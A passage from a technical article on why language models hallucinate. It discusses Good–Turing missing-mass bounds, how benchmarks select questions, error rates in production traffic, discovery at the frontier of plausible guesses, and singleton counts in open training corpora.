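Deduplication doesn't change the true missing mass, as long as it leaves at least one statement of every fact. It can still affect the hallucination rate, because a model trained on fewer copies of a fact may store it less reliably.

### Facts from after the training cutoff

The training text ends at a cutoff date, but new facts keep appearing. The Good–Turing estimate concerns the next document from the same source, which will have changed a year later. If 10% of users' questions concern events since the cutoff, and 5% of the others concern facts that were already missing from the training text, the relevant missing mass is 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 14.5%. This share will usually grow until the developer trains the model on newer text.

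A developer can roughly estimate this growth by setting aside the last month of text and counting how many of its facts don't appear in the earlier text. The singleton rate isn't a good substitute because it includes both obscure facts that would have stayed rare and some facts from just before the cutoff that appear once only because the collection stopped. Kalai and Vempala note that even an article's title may appear only once on its first day, before other documents mention it.

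Facts that change cause a different kind of error. A model that names the person who held an office at its training cutoff may be repeating its training text accurately and still be wrong. This can't happen in Kalai and Vempala's framework, because its source never changes. These errors add to those from missing facts, and a model can't avoid them by declining to answer when it hasn't seen a fact, because it has seen the outdated one. A web search can help with both kinds of error by putting current text into the prompt.

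### Questions that have no true answer

Some prompts rest on a false premise. Kalai and Vempala give the example "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which has no true completion because the elves don't exist. A writer could stop and admit they have no idea, but Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to do so if its training text contains no such retractions. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover these prompts because it assumes that each prompt has exactly one correct answer.

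A base model that accepts a false premise and continues from it is wrong however complete its training text is, so false premises can raise the hallucination rate without changing the missing mass. The increase depends on how often people write such prompts. If 2% of prompts have a false premise and a model plays along with half of them, they contribute one percentage point to its overall hallucination rate. On a test made up entirely of such prompts, the same model would have a hallucination rate of 50%.

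A model has difficulty telling an invented person from a real person whom its training text never mentions, because it has seen neither name. "I don't know" is an acceptable reply about both, but denying that the person exists is wrong if the person is real. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, quote a model that nearly made this mistake. Asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988 (Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo), it replied that it could not find such a player and suggested that the name might be slightly different. When Haas and colleagues had an automatic grader mark replies of this kind repeatedly, its verdicts on whether the model had tried to answer often differed. A false-premise test therefore needs some questions about real but obscure people, since a model that denied the existence of every unfamiliar person would get a perfect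 score on invented names.

### How benchmarks choose their questions

Many published hallucination rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One of the best known is OpenAI's SimpleQA (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*), a set of 4,326 short factual questions designed to be difficult. Question writers saw four answers to each question from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, GPT-3.5 supplied one of the four, which made the questions slightly easier.

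SimpleQA kept questions that earlier models had answered wrongly in at least one of four attempts. Even this mild filter can change a score substantially. In a hypothetical pool, 90% of the questions are easy and a model gets them right 99% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and it gets them right 30% of the time. The model is wrong on 7.9% of the whole pool. If its four attempts at each question are independent, it is wrong at least once on 3.9% of the easy questions and 99.2% of the hard ones. Hard questions then make up 74% of those the filter keeps, and on a fresh attempt the same model is wrong on 51.8% of all the kept questions.

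Later benchmarks often select more strictly for difficult questions. Haas and colleagues reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. When several shared a source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Finally, they dropped questions that all the leading models had answered correctly. This removed only 73 questions but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6. For FACTS Parametric, the memory test in the FACTS suite, the builders took questions of wide interest on the least frequent topics and kept only those that none of five openly available models had answered correctly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used software to generate 6,000 questions meant for experts, and used models from many laboratories to screen them for difficulty.

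Such filters are useful because a test that every model passes can't rank models. But the resulting error rate describes questions selected for difficulty, and it also depends on the habits of the people who wrote them. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions in SimpleQA about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which they attribute to poor incentives for the writers.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) picks subjects at random from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, because fixed question sets often fail to reflect realistic hallucination rates. Random selection avoids question writers' habits in choosing subjects, but it doesn't match how often users ask about each one. Suppose 90% of users' questions are about 10 people out of 1,000, and a model knows about only those 10. It would fail on 99% of randomly chosen people but on only 10% of users' questions.

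Some benchmarks select questions for difficulty, but the answers are probably still in the training text. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if its sources included at least two different websites, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Every answer in FACTS Parametric appears in Wikipedia, which its builders chose because it is widely assumed that all developers train on it. If they do, the missing mass for these questions is close to zero and the lower bound gives no reason to expect any errors. Yet the most accurate model in the results, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to give the correct answer to about 24% of them. Missing facts can't explain those failures, so the likelier causes are in how models store and retrieve what they were trained on.

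Some SimpleQA answers may be missing from the training text. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because publishers of the source pages had used controls that tell AI developers not to collect their content. If missing pages were a major cause of errors, the model should do noticeably worse on these questions. But removing them raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 54.4 to 55.0, so it had done nearly as well on them as on the rest. This is weak evidence against missing pages as a major cause, since the publishers may have added the controls after developers had collected the pages, and other sites may state the same facts.

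Benchmarks also leave out most facts from after the cutoff. SimpleQA's questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023 and have answers that don't change. In AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025. Scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence about errors on recent events.

Published hallucination rates may also use different denominators. Jackson and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. Grok 4 answered 39% of their questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 64% by this definition, so it was wrong on 64% of the remaining 61%, or about 39% of all questions. Only the share of all questions has the same denominator as the error rate in the 2025 bound.

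### Error rates in real traffic

OpenAI has also measured errors on ChatGPT's production traffic, with web browsing enabled. OpenAI's chart for GPT-5 and two older models gives these figures:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
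| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-thinking succeeds o3 and gpt-5-main succeeds GPT-4o. If the first column pools the claims from all responses, GPT-4o made about one incorrect claim per response on average. Only a fifth of its responses contained a major incorrect claim, so most of the incorrect claims were either minor or concentrated in a few responses.

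GPT-4o was wrong on 61% of the questions in SimpleQA, far above either of its rates here. The gap is probably due partly to browsing, which was available in the traffic measurements, and partly to SimpleQA's selection of difficult questions. We also can't compare the traffic rates directly with a theoretical lower bound, because they come from post-trained models that can search the web, and the claims they cover need not be arbitrary facts. To make that comparison, OpenAI would have to identify the questions whose answers were missing from the training text and test a base model on them without search.

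Rates of incorrect claims can be higher in real traffic than on public test prompts. OpenAI also tested five models, including gpt-5-thinking and o3, on LongFact and FActScore, public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. With browsing enabled, all the rates were between 0.6% and 5.7%, whereas o3's rate in traffic was 12.7%.

Even a rate for ordinary use depends heavily on how it is measured. The news site Aigazine reported results from OpenAI's later documentation for GPT-5.2, based on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, and 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the earlier chart. The rate of incorrect claims was about a quarter of the earlier one, but the share of responses with a major error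 was about 50% higher. Changes in the prompts, the grading or the model could explain the difference.

Some announcements give only a relative improvement. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations flagged for factual errors, according to Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. That could describe a fall from 20% to 12.5% or from 2% to 1.25%. Flagged conversations are also selected for failure. In the invented pool of easy and hard questions, a model that retried only the questions it had just got wrong would fail on 62% of them the second time, so it would appear to improve by 38% without having changed. The comparison is therefore fair only if the older model also answered the flagged prompts again.

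## What changes when texts hold several facts or wrong answers are few?

The theorems assume that a document states at most one arbitrary fact, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely than another. An ordinary obituary violates all three assumptions. It states a dozen facts, some with only two possible values (such as whether the person had children), and a reader could guess others from the person's name and birthplace.

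### Several facts in one document

Kalai and Vempala assume one fact per document to keep their notation simple, and they expect their analysis to extend to documents with sets of facts. But they concede that several facts in a document might make language models less likely to hallucinate, in which case their lower bounds would not apply.

They don't explain how this could happen, but one possibility is that some facts imply others. If an obituary gives someone's age and year of death, a model can work out the year of birth to within a year, even if no document states it. Kalai and Vempala note a similar overlap in their example of Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria. It follows that Wilkins has eaten at Salumeria at some point. A model that states this second fact produces something new and true.

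The Good–Turing estimate still works when each document states several facts. Dividing the number of facts that appear in only one document by the number of documents estimates how many new facts the next document will contain. If each of the ten village documents gave a birthday and an occupation, and nine of these facts appeared in only one document, the eleventh document should contain about 0.9 new facts, or 45% of the two it states.

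However, the estimate becomes less reliable because facts in the same document are sampled together. With one fact per document, replacing a document changes the singleton rate by at most 2/n, and the guarantees on sampling error rely on this limit. An official register that lists 1,000 founding dates is still a single draw, but it can change the count of singletons by a thousand times as much.

Treating each whole document as one fact doesn't avoid the problem. Nearly every long document is unique, so the singleton rate would be close to 100%. But a model could combine ten facts from ten different documents it had seen into a new biography, which would be far more likely to be true than a random unseen one. The equal-chances assumption therefore fails, and the bound doesn't apply.

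### Errors per claim and errors per answer

Longer answers have higher measured error rates when one false claim is enough to count the whole answer as an error. Kalai and colleagues use this rule to fit requests such as "Write a biography" into their framework, although they add that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The model's error rate is then about 40% under their definition, while a benchmark that counts individual claims would report 5%.

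The 40% figure assumes that errors are independent. The share of answers containing an error would be only 5% if every such answer were wrong in all its claims, and 50% if no answer contained more than one error. Errors from missing facts probably cluster, because when someone's birthday is absent from the training text, other facts about them are likely to be absent too. If the model made no errors for half of the people and got 10% of its claims wrong for the other half, 33% of answers would contain an error.

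In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, split each biography into single claims, and had a language model check the claims against Wikipedia and then, if necessary, Google results. About 5.5% of claims were wrong in the 100-word biographies and 9.5% in the 500-word ones. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the rate rose from 1.9% to 3.1%.

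The error rate per claim therefore also depends on length. If the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a short biography, and claims are evenly spread, about 10.5% of the claims in the remaining 400 words are wrong. The increase in the error rate is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the automatic checker disagreed with the majority of human annotators on about 11% of the claims they both judged, which is more than the error rates it reported.

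Zhao and colleagues found a weak correlation, about 0.1, between errors in neighbouring claims, and almost none between errors in claims further apart. This supports treating errors as independent within an answer, but not across answers. They compared each claim with its own biography's average error rate, so the correlation can't show whether some biographies contain many more errors than others.

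They also tested whether one mistake leads to others. They replaced the first sentence of a biography with a false version and had GPT-4o continue. The share of correct claims in the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. To explain the effect of length, they favor the idea that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and moves on to less reliable ones. In support of this, they found that accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several. The less reliable facts could be missing from the training text or just poorly stored, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

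The singleton rate is measured per fact, so we should compare it with the error rate per claim. In one of the experiments, GPT-4o's biographies contained about 60 claims after the first sentence. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, about 95% of answers that long would contain an error. Comparing this 95% with a missing mass of 5% would suggest a large unexplained excess, even if missing facts had caused every error.

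Error rates per claim can also mislead, because a model can lower them by adding safe statements. If an answer has one error among ten claims, adding ten obviously true ones lowers the rate from 10% to 5% without removing the error.

### Questions with few wrong answers

The 2025 bound subtracts 2/W, where W is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt. The table shows the effect when the missing mass is 20%, miscalibration is zero, and there is enough training data to ignore the sampling term. The last column gives the error rate of the calibrated memorising model described earlier, which guesses only at missing answers.

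| Question | W | 2/W | Proved floor | Error rate of the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 364 | 0.005 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Birth month | 11 | 0.18 | 1.8% | 18.3% |
| Day of the week of birth | 6 | 0.33 | none | 17.1% |
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 | none | 10.0% |

The memorising model's error rate falls because guessing gets easier. A random guess at a month is right one time in twelve, and a random yes or no is right half the time. The proved floor falls much faster, mostly because the proof is loose when there are few wrong answers. It counts an acceptable response as misclassified if the model gives it a probability of 1/W or less, but the model may still produce that response up to 1/W of the time. The proof therefore subtracts 1/W for each of the two acceptable responses on every prompt, although only 20% of the answers are missing.

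For yes-or-no questions, even a tighter proof could not give a positive lower bound on errors that holds for every model. The threshold in the newer definition of miscalibration is 1/W, which is 1 here, and no probability can exceed 1. Every model therefore has zero miscalibration, including one that always answers "I don't know" and never makes an error.

Because W is a minimum over all prompts, a single yes-or-no question among a million birthday questions raises the subtracted term to 2. Applying the theorem to each kind of question separately avoids this, but then only training examples of that kind count. If 1% of 100 million examples concern birthdays, the sampling term for birthdays is 11.8 points (for a million examples) instead of 1.5 points (for 100 million). The 2024 formula doesn't help with short lists of answers either, because its true-to-false term for birth months is about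 27 at 99% confidence.

Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and no option to abstain:

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible error rate on the validity test

C is the smallest number of choices for any question. The validity test, described earlier, has a classifier separate valid statements from random errors, and the last factor is the lowest error rate that any model of a given type could reach on that test. This bound holds even with two choices and doesn't subtract miscalibration. It applies to the trigram model that can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow.

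However, this bound doesn't cover missing facts. Its last factor, the lowest possible error rate, is a minimum over all models of the given type, including any that happen to contain the right answers. A network large enough to store every birthday could in principle hold the correct list, even if no training text would lead it there. For networks of that size, the lowest possible error rate is zero, which makes the bound zero too.

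A direct calculation is more useful for missing facts. If the correct answer is equally likely to be any of C choices, a model that has to answer is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, whichever it guesses. With a missing mass of 20%, a model that answers every yes-or-no question is wrong on at least 10% of them on average, whether or not it is calibrated.

The number of wrong answers also depends on how precise an answer has to be. Kalai and colleagues contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". A random guess at an unknown birthday is wrong 99.7% of the time if it names a date, 91.7% if it names a month and 75% if it names a season. A model can therefore hallucinate less about the same missing facts by answering less precisely. Kalai and Vempala similarly suggest defining the set of possible citations to leave out minor variations such as authors' middle names, which would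 fall in a grey area between fact and hallucination.

### Facts that a model can partly guess

These calculations assume that all possible answers are equally likely. Kalai and Vempala describe this kind of regularity as the most important of their assumptions about facts, but concede it may fail for facts with "a mild systematic component". Their example is people who eat predictable lunches. If there were many such people, a model could learn their habits and hallucinate less.

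Suppose a model can correctly guess 30% of the facts missing from its training text, so it errs on only 70% of them. If the missing mass is 20% and the model goes beyond its training text 20% of the time, its hallucination rate is 14% instead of 20%.

A calibrated model may not get the full benefit of such clues. Suppose that the clues give one answer for each missing fact a 30% chance and spread the other 70% thinly over hundreds of answers. A model that always gave the most likely answer would be right 30% of the time. But a base model that matches these probabilities gives that answer only 30% of the time, so it is right in about 9% of cases (30% × 30%), and its hallucination rate would be 18.2%. To reach 14%, it would have to give the most likely answer every time, which would make it miscalibrated because it would assign 100% probability to answers that are right only 30% of the time.

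Misleading clues are unlikely to raise the error rate much when there are hundreds of possible answers, because a random guess is already almost always wrong. With two possible answers, a random guess is wrong half of the time, and a model that applied a false rule could be wrong more often than that.

Kalai and Vempala's relaxed assumption, which lets some unseen statements be r times as likely as the average one, can't measure this effect. Suppose someone has the same lunch on 30% of days, and the average unseen statement about lunch has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. An unseen statement about that person's usual lunch is then 300,000 times as likely to be true as the average. At 99% confidence, the true-to-false term rises from 0.0003 to 90, so the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination. This happens even if all other lunches are unpredictable and the model hallucinates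 almost as often as before, so the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of a low hallucination rate.

### A frontier of plausible guesses

Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the framework to allow for facts that a model can partly predict. They wanted to study scientific discovery, which the original assumptions leave almost no room for. In their version, a discovery is a true statement that was absent from the training text. They divide all statements into three bands:

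- The observed band contains the statements in the training text. They also treat statements whose truth the text already settles as belonging with it.
- The frontier contains unseen statements that the text makes plausible without settling them. Given the training text, each is true with a probability between α and β, where both numbers lie strictly between 0 and 1.
- The arbitrary band contains all other unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions still hold here, so almost all of these statements are false.

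A model that makes guesses on the frontier will sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the ratio between the two the discovery–hallucination exchange rate, and prove that it has these limits:

α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected frontier hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β)

If every frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, the model will produce one hallucination per discovery on average. If the probabilities range from 10% to 50%, the average will be between one and nine, depending on which statements the model produces most often. A β close to 1 allows fewer hallucinations per discovery, but the frontier then includes safer, more incremental conjectures. A very low α lets in ambitious conjectures that are mostly wrong.

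The proof relies on the model's probabilities being fixed once training has finished. The expected share of true statements among its frontier guesses is therefore a weighted average, γ, of those guesses' chances of being true. This average must lie between α and β, and the ratio of discoveries to hallucinations is γ/(1 − γ).

Some of the model's new statements will fall in the arbitrary band instead. Uzunoglu and colleagues call the fraction that do so the frontier leakage. Ignoring the rare truths in the arbitrary band, we get:

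expected hallucination rate = innovation rate × (1 − (1 − leakage) × γ)

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are new, the leakage is 40%, and γ is one half. Arbitrary statements then make up 8% of all outputs and are nearly all false. Frontier statements make up 12%, and half of them are true. The model therefore makes discoveries in 6% of its outputs and hallucinates in 14%, as in the example of the model that could guess 30% of missing facts. If the leakage is 100%, the model makes no frontier statements and almost all its new statements are false, as in Kalai and Vempala's framework.

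The same correction applies to a lower bound. The earlier example, with a singleton rate of 0.20 and a miscalibration of 0.05, had a floor of 14.35%. With a leakage of 40% and a γ of one half, the corresponding minimum for the expected hallucination rate is about 10.0%. The corrected bound also requires that no group of statements used to measure calibration contain both observed and frontier statements.

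Under that condition, Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove an upper and a lower bound on the expected rate of discovery. Both hold with probability 1 − δ:

discovery rate ≤ β × (singleton rate + miscalibration + √(3 ln(3/δ) / n))

discovery rate ≥ α × (1 − leakage) × (Kalai and Vempala's floor)

For the same example, with α at 0.1, β at 0.5 and a leakage of 40%, the discovery rate must lie between 0.9% and 12.7%. The singleton rate appears in both limits because it estimates how much of the source is missing from the training text. It doesn't estimate how much of the model's output outside that text will be false.

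The exchange rate follows almost directly from the definition of the frontier. If each candidate has at most a 50% chance of being true given the training text, at least half of the candidates a model produces will be false on average. This limit applies to guesses based on the training text alone. A model that checks its conjectures with experiments or a proof checker before stating them has more information and can discard some of the false ones. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination even if a model continues to innovate.

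Applying the theory to a real model requires values for α and β, which Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge are difficult to estimate. In their materials science and genomics experiments, they vary the share of once-seen facts but don't measure α or β. They do estimate leakage, by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and treating a wrong answer that appears only once as arbitrary, since scattered guesses rarely repeat. This method is rough because a plausible but unlikely frontier guess may also appear only once. The framework therefore explains why real hallucination rates may be lower than the original bound, but it doesn't yet establish how much lower.

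### Which way the assumptions push the rate

A minimum hallucination rate proved for error-free training text should also hold for messier text, but this reasoning doesn't extend to the assumptions that falsehoods are plentiful and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Both assumptions make the model's task harder by leaving it no basis for guessing, so relaxing either can lower the true minimum.

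| Assumption | How realistic it is | Effect on the hallucination rate when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each document states at most one fact | Rarely true of articles, biographies or long answers | Raises the rate per answer as claims accumulate; may lower the rate per claim if facts imply each other |
| Plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths | Realistic for exact dates, names and titles, but not for yes-or-no questions or short lists | Lowers the rate, because more guesses are right; the proved floor falls much faster |
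| All unseen statements are equally likely to be true | Close to true for birthdays, but not for habits or facts that follow partial patterns | Usually lowers the rate, by an amount that depends on how well the model uses the clues |

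## How many facts appear only once in real training data?

Computing the floor for a real model requires measuring the singleton rate of its training data and the model's miscalibration, both on the same kind of fact. The two singleton rates that people usually quote are illustrations rather than measurements, and either could be far from the truth. Kalai and colleagues introduce their figure of 20% for birthdays with the word "if", and Kalai and Vempala write only that "one could imagine" half of the posts about people's lunches occurring exactly once.

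Nobody appears to have published a singleton rate for any kind of fact in the full training data of a large model. Researchers have counted how often named entities (such as people, places and organisations) and the facts in certain tests occur in open collections of text. These counts allow rough estimates.

### Mentions and distinct facts

Suppose a training set gives 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's ten times each. Then 20% of the birthdays appear only once, but the singleton rate is a share of all 820 birthday statements, so it is 20/820, or 2.4%. In a much larger set with the same proportions, the 2025 formula would give a calibrated model a floor of about 1.9%, roughly a tenth of the floor it would give if the singleton rate were 20%.

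| People mentioned once | Other people | Singletons as a share of distinct birthdays | Singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80, ten times each | 20% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 80, a hundred times each | 20% | 0.25% |
| 200 | 80, ten times each | 71% | 20% |

The phrase "20% of birthday facts" fits the first two rows, but the theorem requires a training set like the third row's, where most people's birthdays appear only once. In the second row, making the famous people ten times as famous cuts the singleton rate to about a tenth, even though the number of obscure people stays the same.

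The same ambiguity affects one of Kalai and Vempala's reasons for expecting singletons in a collection as large as the web. Besides public meeting notes, which may contain facts that nobody repeats, they point to power-law distributions, in which a few items are very common and many are rare. They note that in such data a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. But that is a fraction of distinct entities, so the singleton rate can still fall towards zero.

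For example, suppose the probability of the r-th most common fact is proportional to 1/r². In any large sample, about half of the distinct facts will be singletons. But the number of distinct facts grows only with the square root of the number of documents, so a hundred times as many documents contain ten times as many singletons, and the singleton rate falls to a tenth. The rate falls more slowly if the tail is heavier. If the probability is proportional to 1/r^1.25, about 80% of the distinct facts are singletons, and a hundredfold increase in documents divides the singleton rate by only 2.5. Larger training sets therefore reduce the lower bound in both cases, but the size of the reduction depends on the tail, which nobody has measured for facts.

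### Why facts are hard to count

The developers of most leading models keep their training text private, so outsiders can't count anything in it. The main exceptions are research models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers released the text along with the models. Even when the text is available, a computer can't count facts the way it counts words.

If one writer gives a birthday as 3 May 1950 and another mentions that the same person turned 70 on 3 May 2020, a program that fails to match the two will count two singletons instead of one fact stated twice. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each fact has only one wording. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty when the Good–Turing estimate is used instead to predict how many new items further sampling from a model would produce. Unmerged paraphrases inflate the number of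 items seen once, so the paper treats its estimates as upper bounds.

Counting a fact's mentions by searching for a name can miss relevant passages and include irrelevant ones. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A search for the full name misses passages that call the team "Buffalo" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. *LMEnt* introduces an index of English Wikipedia that identifies which entity each phrase refers to, and compares it with ordinary text searches. In a check by a language model, over 97% of the passages found through the index mentioned the right entity, compared with 84% for a search on exact names and 27% for one that also accepted aliases and ignored capital letters. Missed passages can make a repeated fact look like a singleton, and a single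 false match can make a singleton look repeated, though a few such errors hardly matter for a fact with a thousand mentions.

Facts also overlap. If one obituary gives a full date of birth and two other pages give just the year, only the full date is a singleton. Anyone counting singletons has to decide which of the two to treat as the fact.

They must also decide which facts to count as one kind. Suppose the 20 people mentioned once in the example are private citizens and the 80 others are politicians. The singleton rate is 100% for private citizens' birthdays, zero for politicians' and 2.4% for both together. All three figures are valid, and the combined one is low because private citizens account for only 20 of the 820 statements. A published floor would therefore mean little without a definition of the kind of fact it covers. That definition can't depend on the counts. Defining a kind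 of fact as "birthdays that appear once" would give a singleton rate of 100%, but the Good–Turing estimate would no longer apply.

### Counts in open corpora

Most studies of open training data count how often a fact's subject and answer occur near each other, rather than trying to recognise statements of the fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) does this for Dolma, the collection used to train an early OLMo model, by counting documents that contain both names. A search for "France" and "Paris" finds both English and French documents, so the count combines the two languages. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also reconstructs the batches of text that OLMo saw during training, which allows a count up to any point in training. Such counts are useful for comparing common facts with rarer ones, but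 they are poor at identifying singletons because two names can appear in a document that doesn't state how they are related.

The facts in these studies are also rarely obscure. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) counted how often the two members of a pair occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, and grouped the pairs by frequency. Pairs in the low-count group occurred 210 to 239 times for one set of general questions and 101 to 152 times for books. For countries and their capitals, the median in the low-count group was 4,897, although one pair occurred only once. We can't use a test made of such facts to work out how many singletons the whole collection contains.

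Counts of entities cover rarer items. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that the names of 215 countries and territories follow a power law in the training text of OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less. But every country is much better known than a typical person in an obituary.

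The Wikipedia index of Gottesman and colleagues comes closest to a singleton rate. They counted how many times other pages link to each entity:

| Links to the entity | Number of entities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 993,000 |
| 2–10 | 2.2 million |
| 11–100 | 967,000 |
| 101–1,000 | 141,000 |
| More than 1,000 | 13,000 |

About 23% of these 4.3 million entities have exactly one link. The singleton rate is only 0.9%, because it is the share of all 115 million links that go to those entities. The gap between the two figures is even wider than in the birthday example. Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention of an entity on each page, so the number of links to an entity is close to the number of pages that mention it. That number suits the Good–Turing estimate better than a count of every mention would.

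The index also contains about 3 million unlinked entities that software found in the text. If each had exactly one mention, the combined singleton rate would rise to about 3.4%. That is a generous upper limit, since some of these entities must occur more than once and the linked entities also have many unlinked mentions.

These percentages are for entities, and the rate for facts is probably much higher. Thirty pages may mention a footballer even though only one of them gives the player's birthday. Wikipedia normally has one article per person, so if we counted only Wikipedia, a large share of birthdays might be singletons. Most of those dates also appear elsewhere on the web, and a model trained on both would see them more than once. Wikipedia's pages also aren't independent draws, because its editors avoid writing a second article on the same subject. The figures of 0.9% and 3.4% therefore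 aren't upper bounds on the singleton rate for birthdays, but they show that items seen once can make up a large share of all items and a very small share of mentions.

### How accuracy rises with frequency

Nobody has directly counted the facts that appear only once, so researchers often cite evidence that models answer questions about common facts better than questions about rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues established this in 2023 by counting relevant documents in training data. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the result by measuring separately how often an entity occurs and how often a particular name for it occurs. Pythia-12B's accuracy rose with both, and more strongly with the frequency of the entity.

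Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on the same text from English Wikipedia. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about facts and, for each question, counted the sentences in the training text that contained both the subject and the correct answer. The models were right 26% to 33% of the time on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79% to 89% of the time on more frequent facts. The models' overall scores imply that only about 3% of the questions were about the more frequent facts.

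To describe how accuracy changes in between, Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve:

accuracy = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of sentences, and α measures how quickly a model learns from repetition. For the model with the highest α, 0.12, the curve gives an accuracy of 12% at zero sentences, 19% at one, 34% at ten and 49% at a hundred. The curve fits less well for very common facts. It gives only 62% at a thousand sentences and doesn't reach 85%, the model's actual accuracy on the frequent group, until about three million.

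Gottesman and colleagues found a similar gap in models that had to generate the answer. A model they trained on Wikipedia correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test made up mostly of rare facts, but 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often occur together in the training text. OLMo-2-1B, which trained on about a thousand times as much text, correctly answered 13.9% of all the questions and 74% of those with frequent pairs. How often the subject and answer occurred together predicted accuracy better than visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, which researchers often use as a substitute for that count.

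The two studies had different results on which facts larger models know better. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with frequent facts and made little difference to rare ones. Christoph and colleagues found that their larger models improved on rarer facts but had no clear advantage on the most frequent ones. The studies used different tests and ranges of model sizes, so it isn't safe to extend either pattern to models hundreds of times larger.

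The zero end of a curve of accuracy against frequency doesn't show how often a model errs on facts it never saw, because a fact with a count of zero may still be in the training data. Christoph and colleagues attribute the 12% accuracy at zero partly to their simple matching, which overlooks some statements, and partly to educated guesses from related facts. A model can also pick the right option by luck. Even a perfect measurement at zero would give only the error rate on missing facts. The floor depends on how much of the source is missing, which the curve doesn't measure.

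Part of the rise may come from using frequency itself as a clue rather than from memory. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that larger countries appear more often in OLMo's training text, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model asked which of two countries is larger could do fairly well by naming the one it has seen more often, without having stored either area.

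The curves are better evidence about errors on facts mentioned at least once. Real models improve gradually over hundreds or thousands of mentions, whereas the memorising model from earlier sections would reach perfect accuracy at the first. When a fact's subject and answer appear together in more than a thousand sentences, the training text has almost certainly stated the fact, so the missing mass can't explain a model's error on it. The models of Christoph and colleagues failed on 11% to 21% of such facts. Those models are tiny by current standards, and the rates would be lower for a large one, but errors of this kind add to any lower bound.

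### Invented references

Kalai and Vempala expect a low singleton rate for the titles of published books and articles, so these titles offer a test of whether hallucination is rare where the lower bound is near zero. They argue that even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, their institutions' web pages and several indexes that compete to be complete. They didn't count references in any training set, but the rate could be low even if many papers were rarely mentioned. If half of all papers appeared only once and the other half 20 times on average, the singleton rate would be 1/21, or 4.8%.

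Models have invented references far more often than that. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces the research back to a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 had made up 18%. Later models still invent references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark in which 13 models hallucinated between 14% and 95% of their citations.

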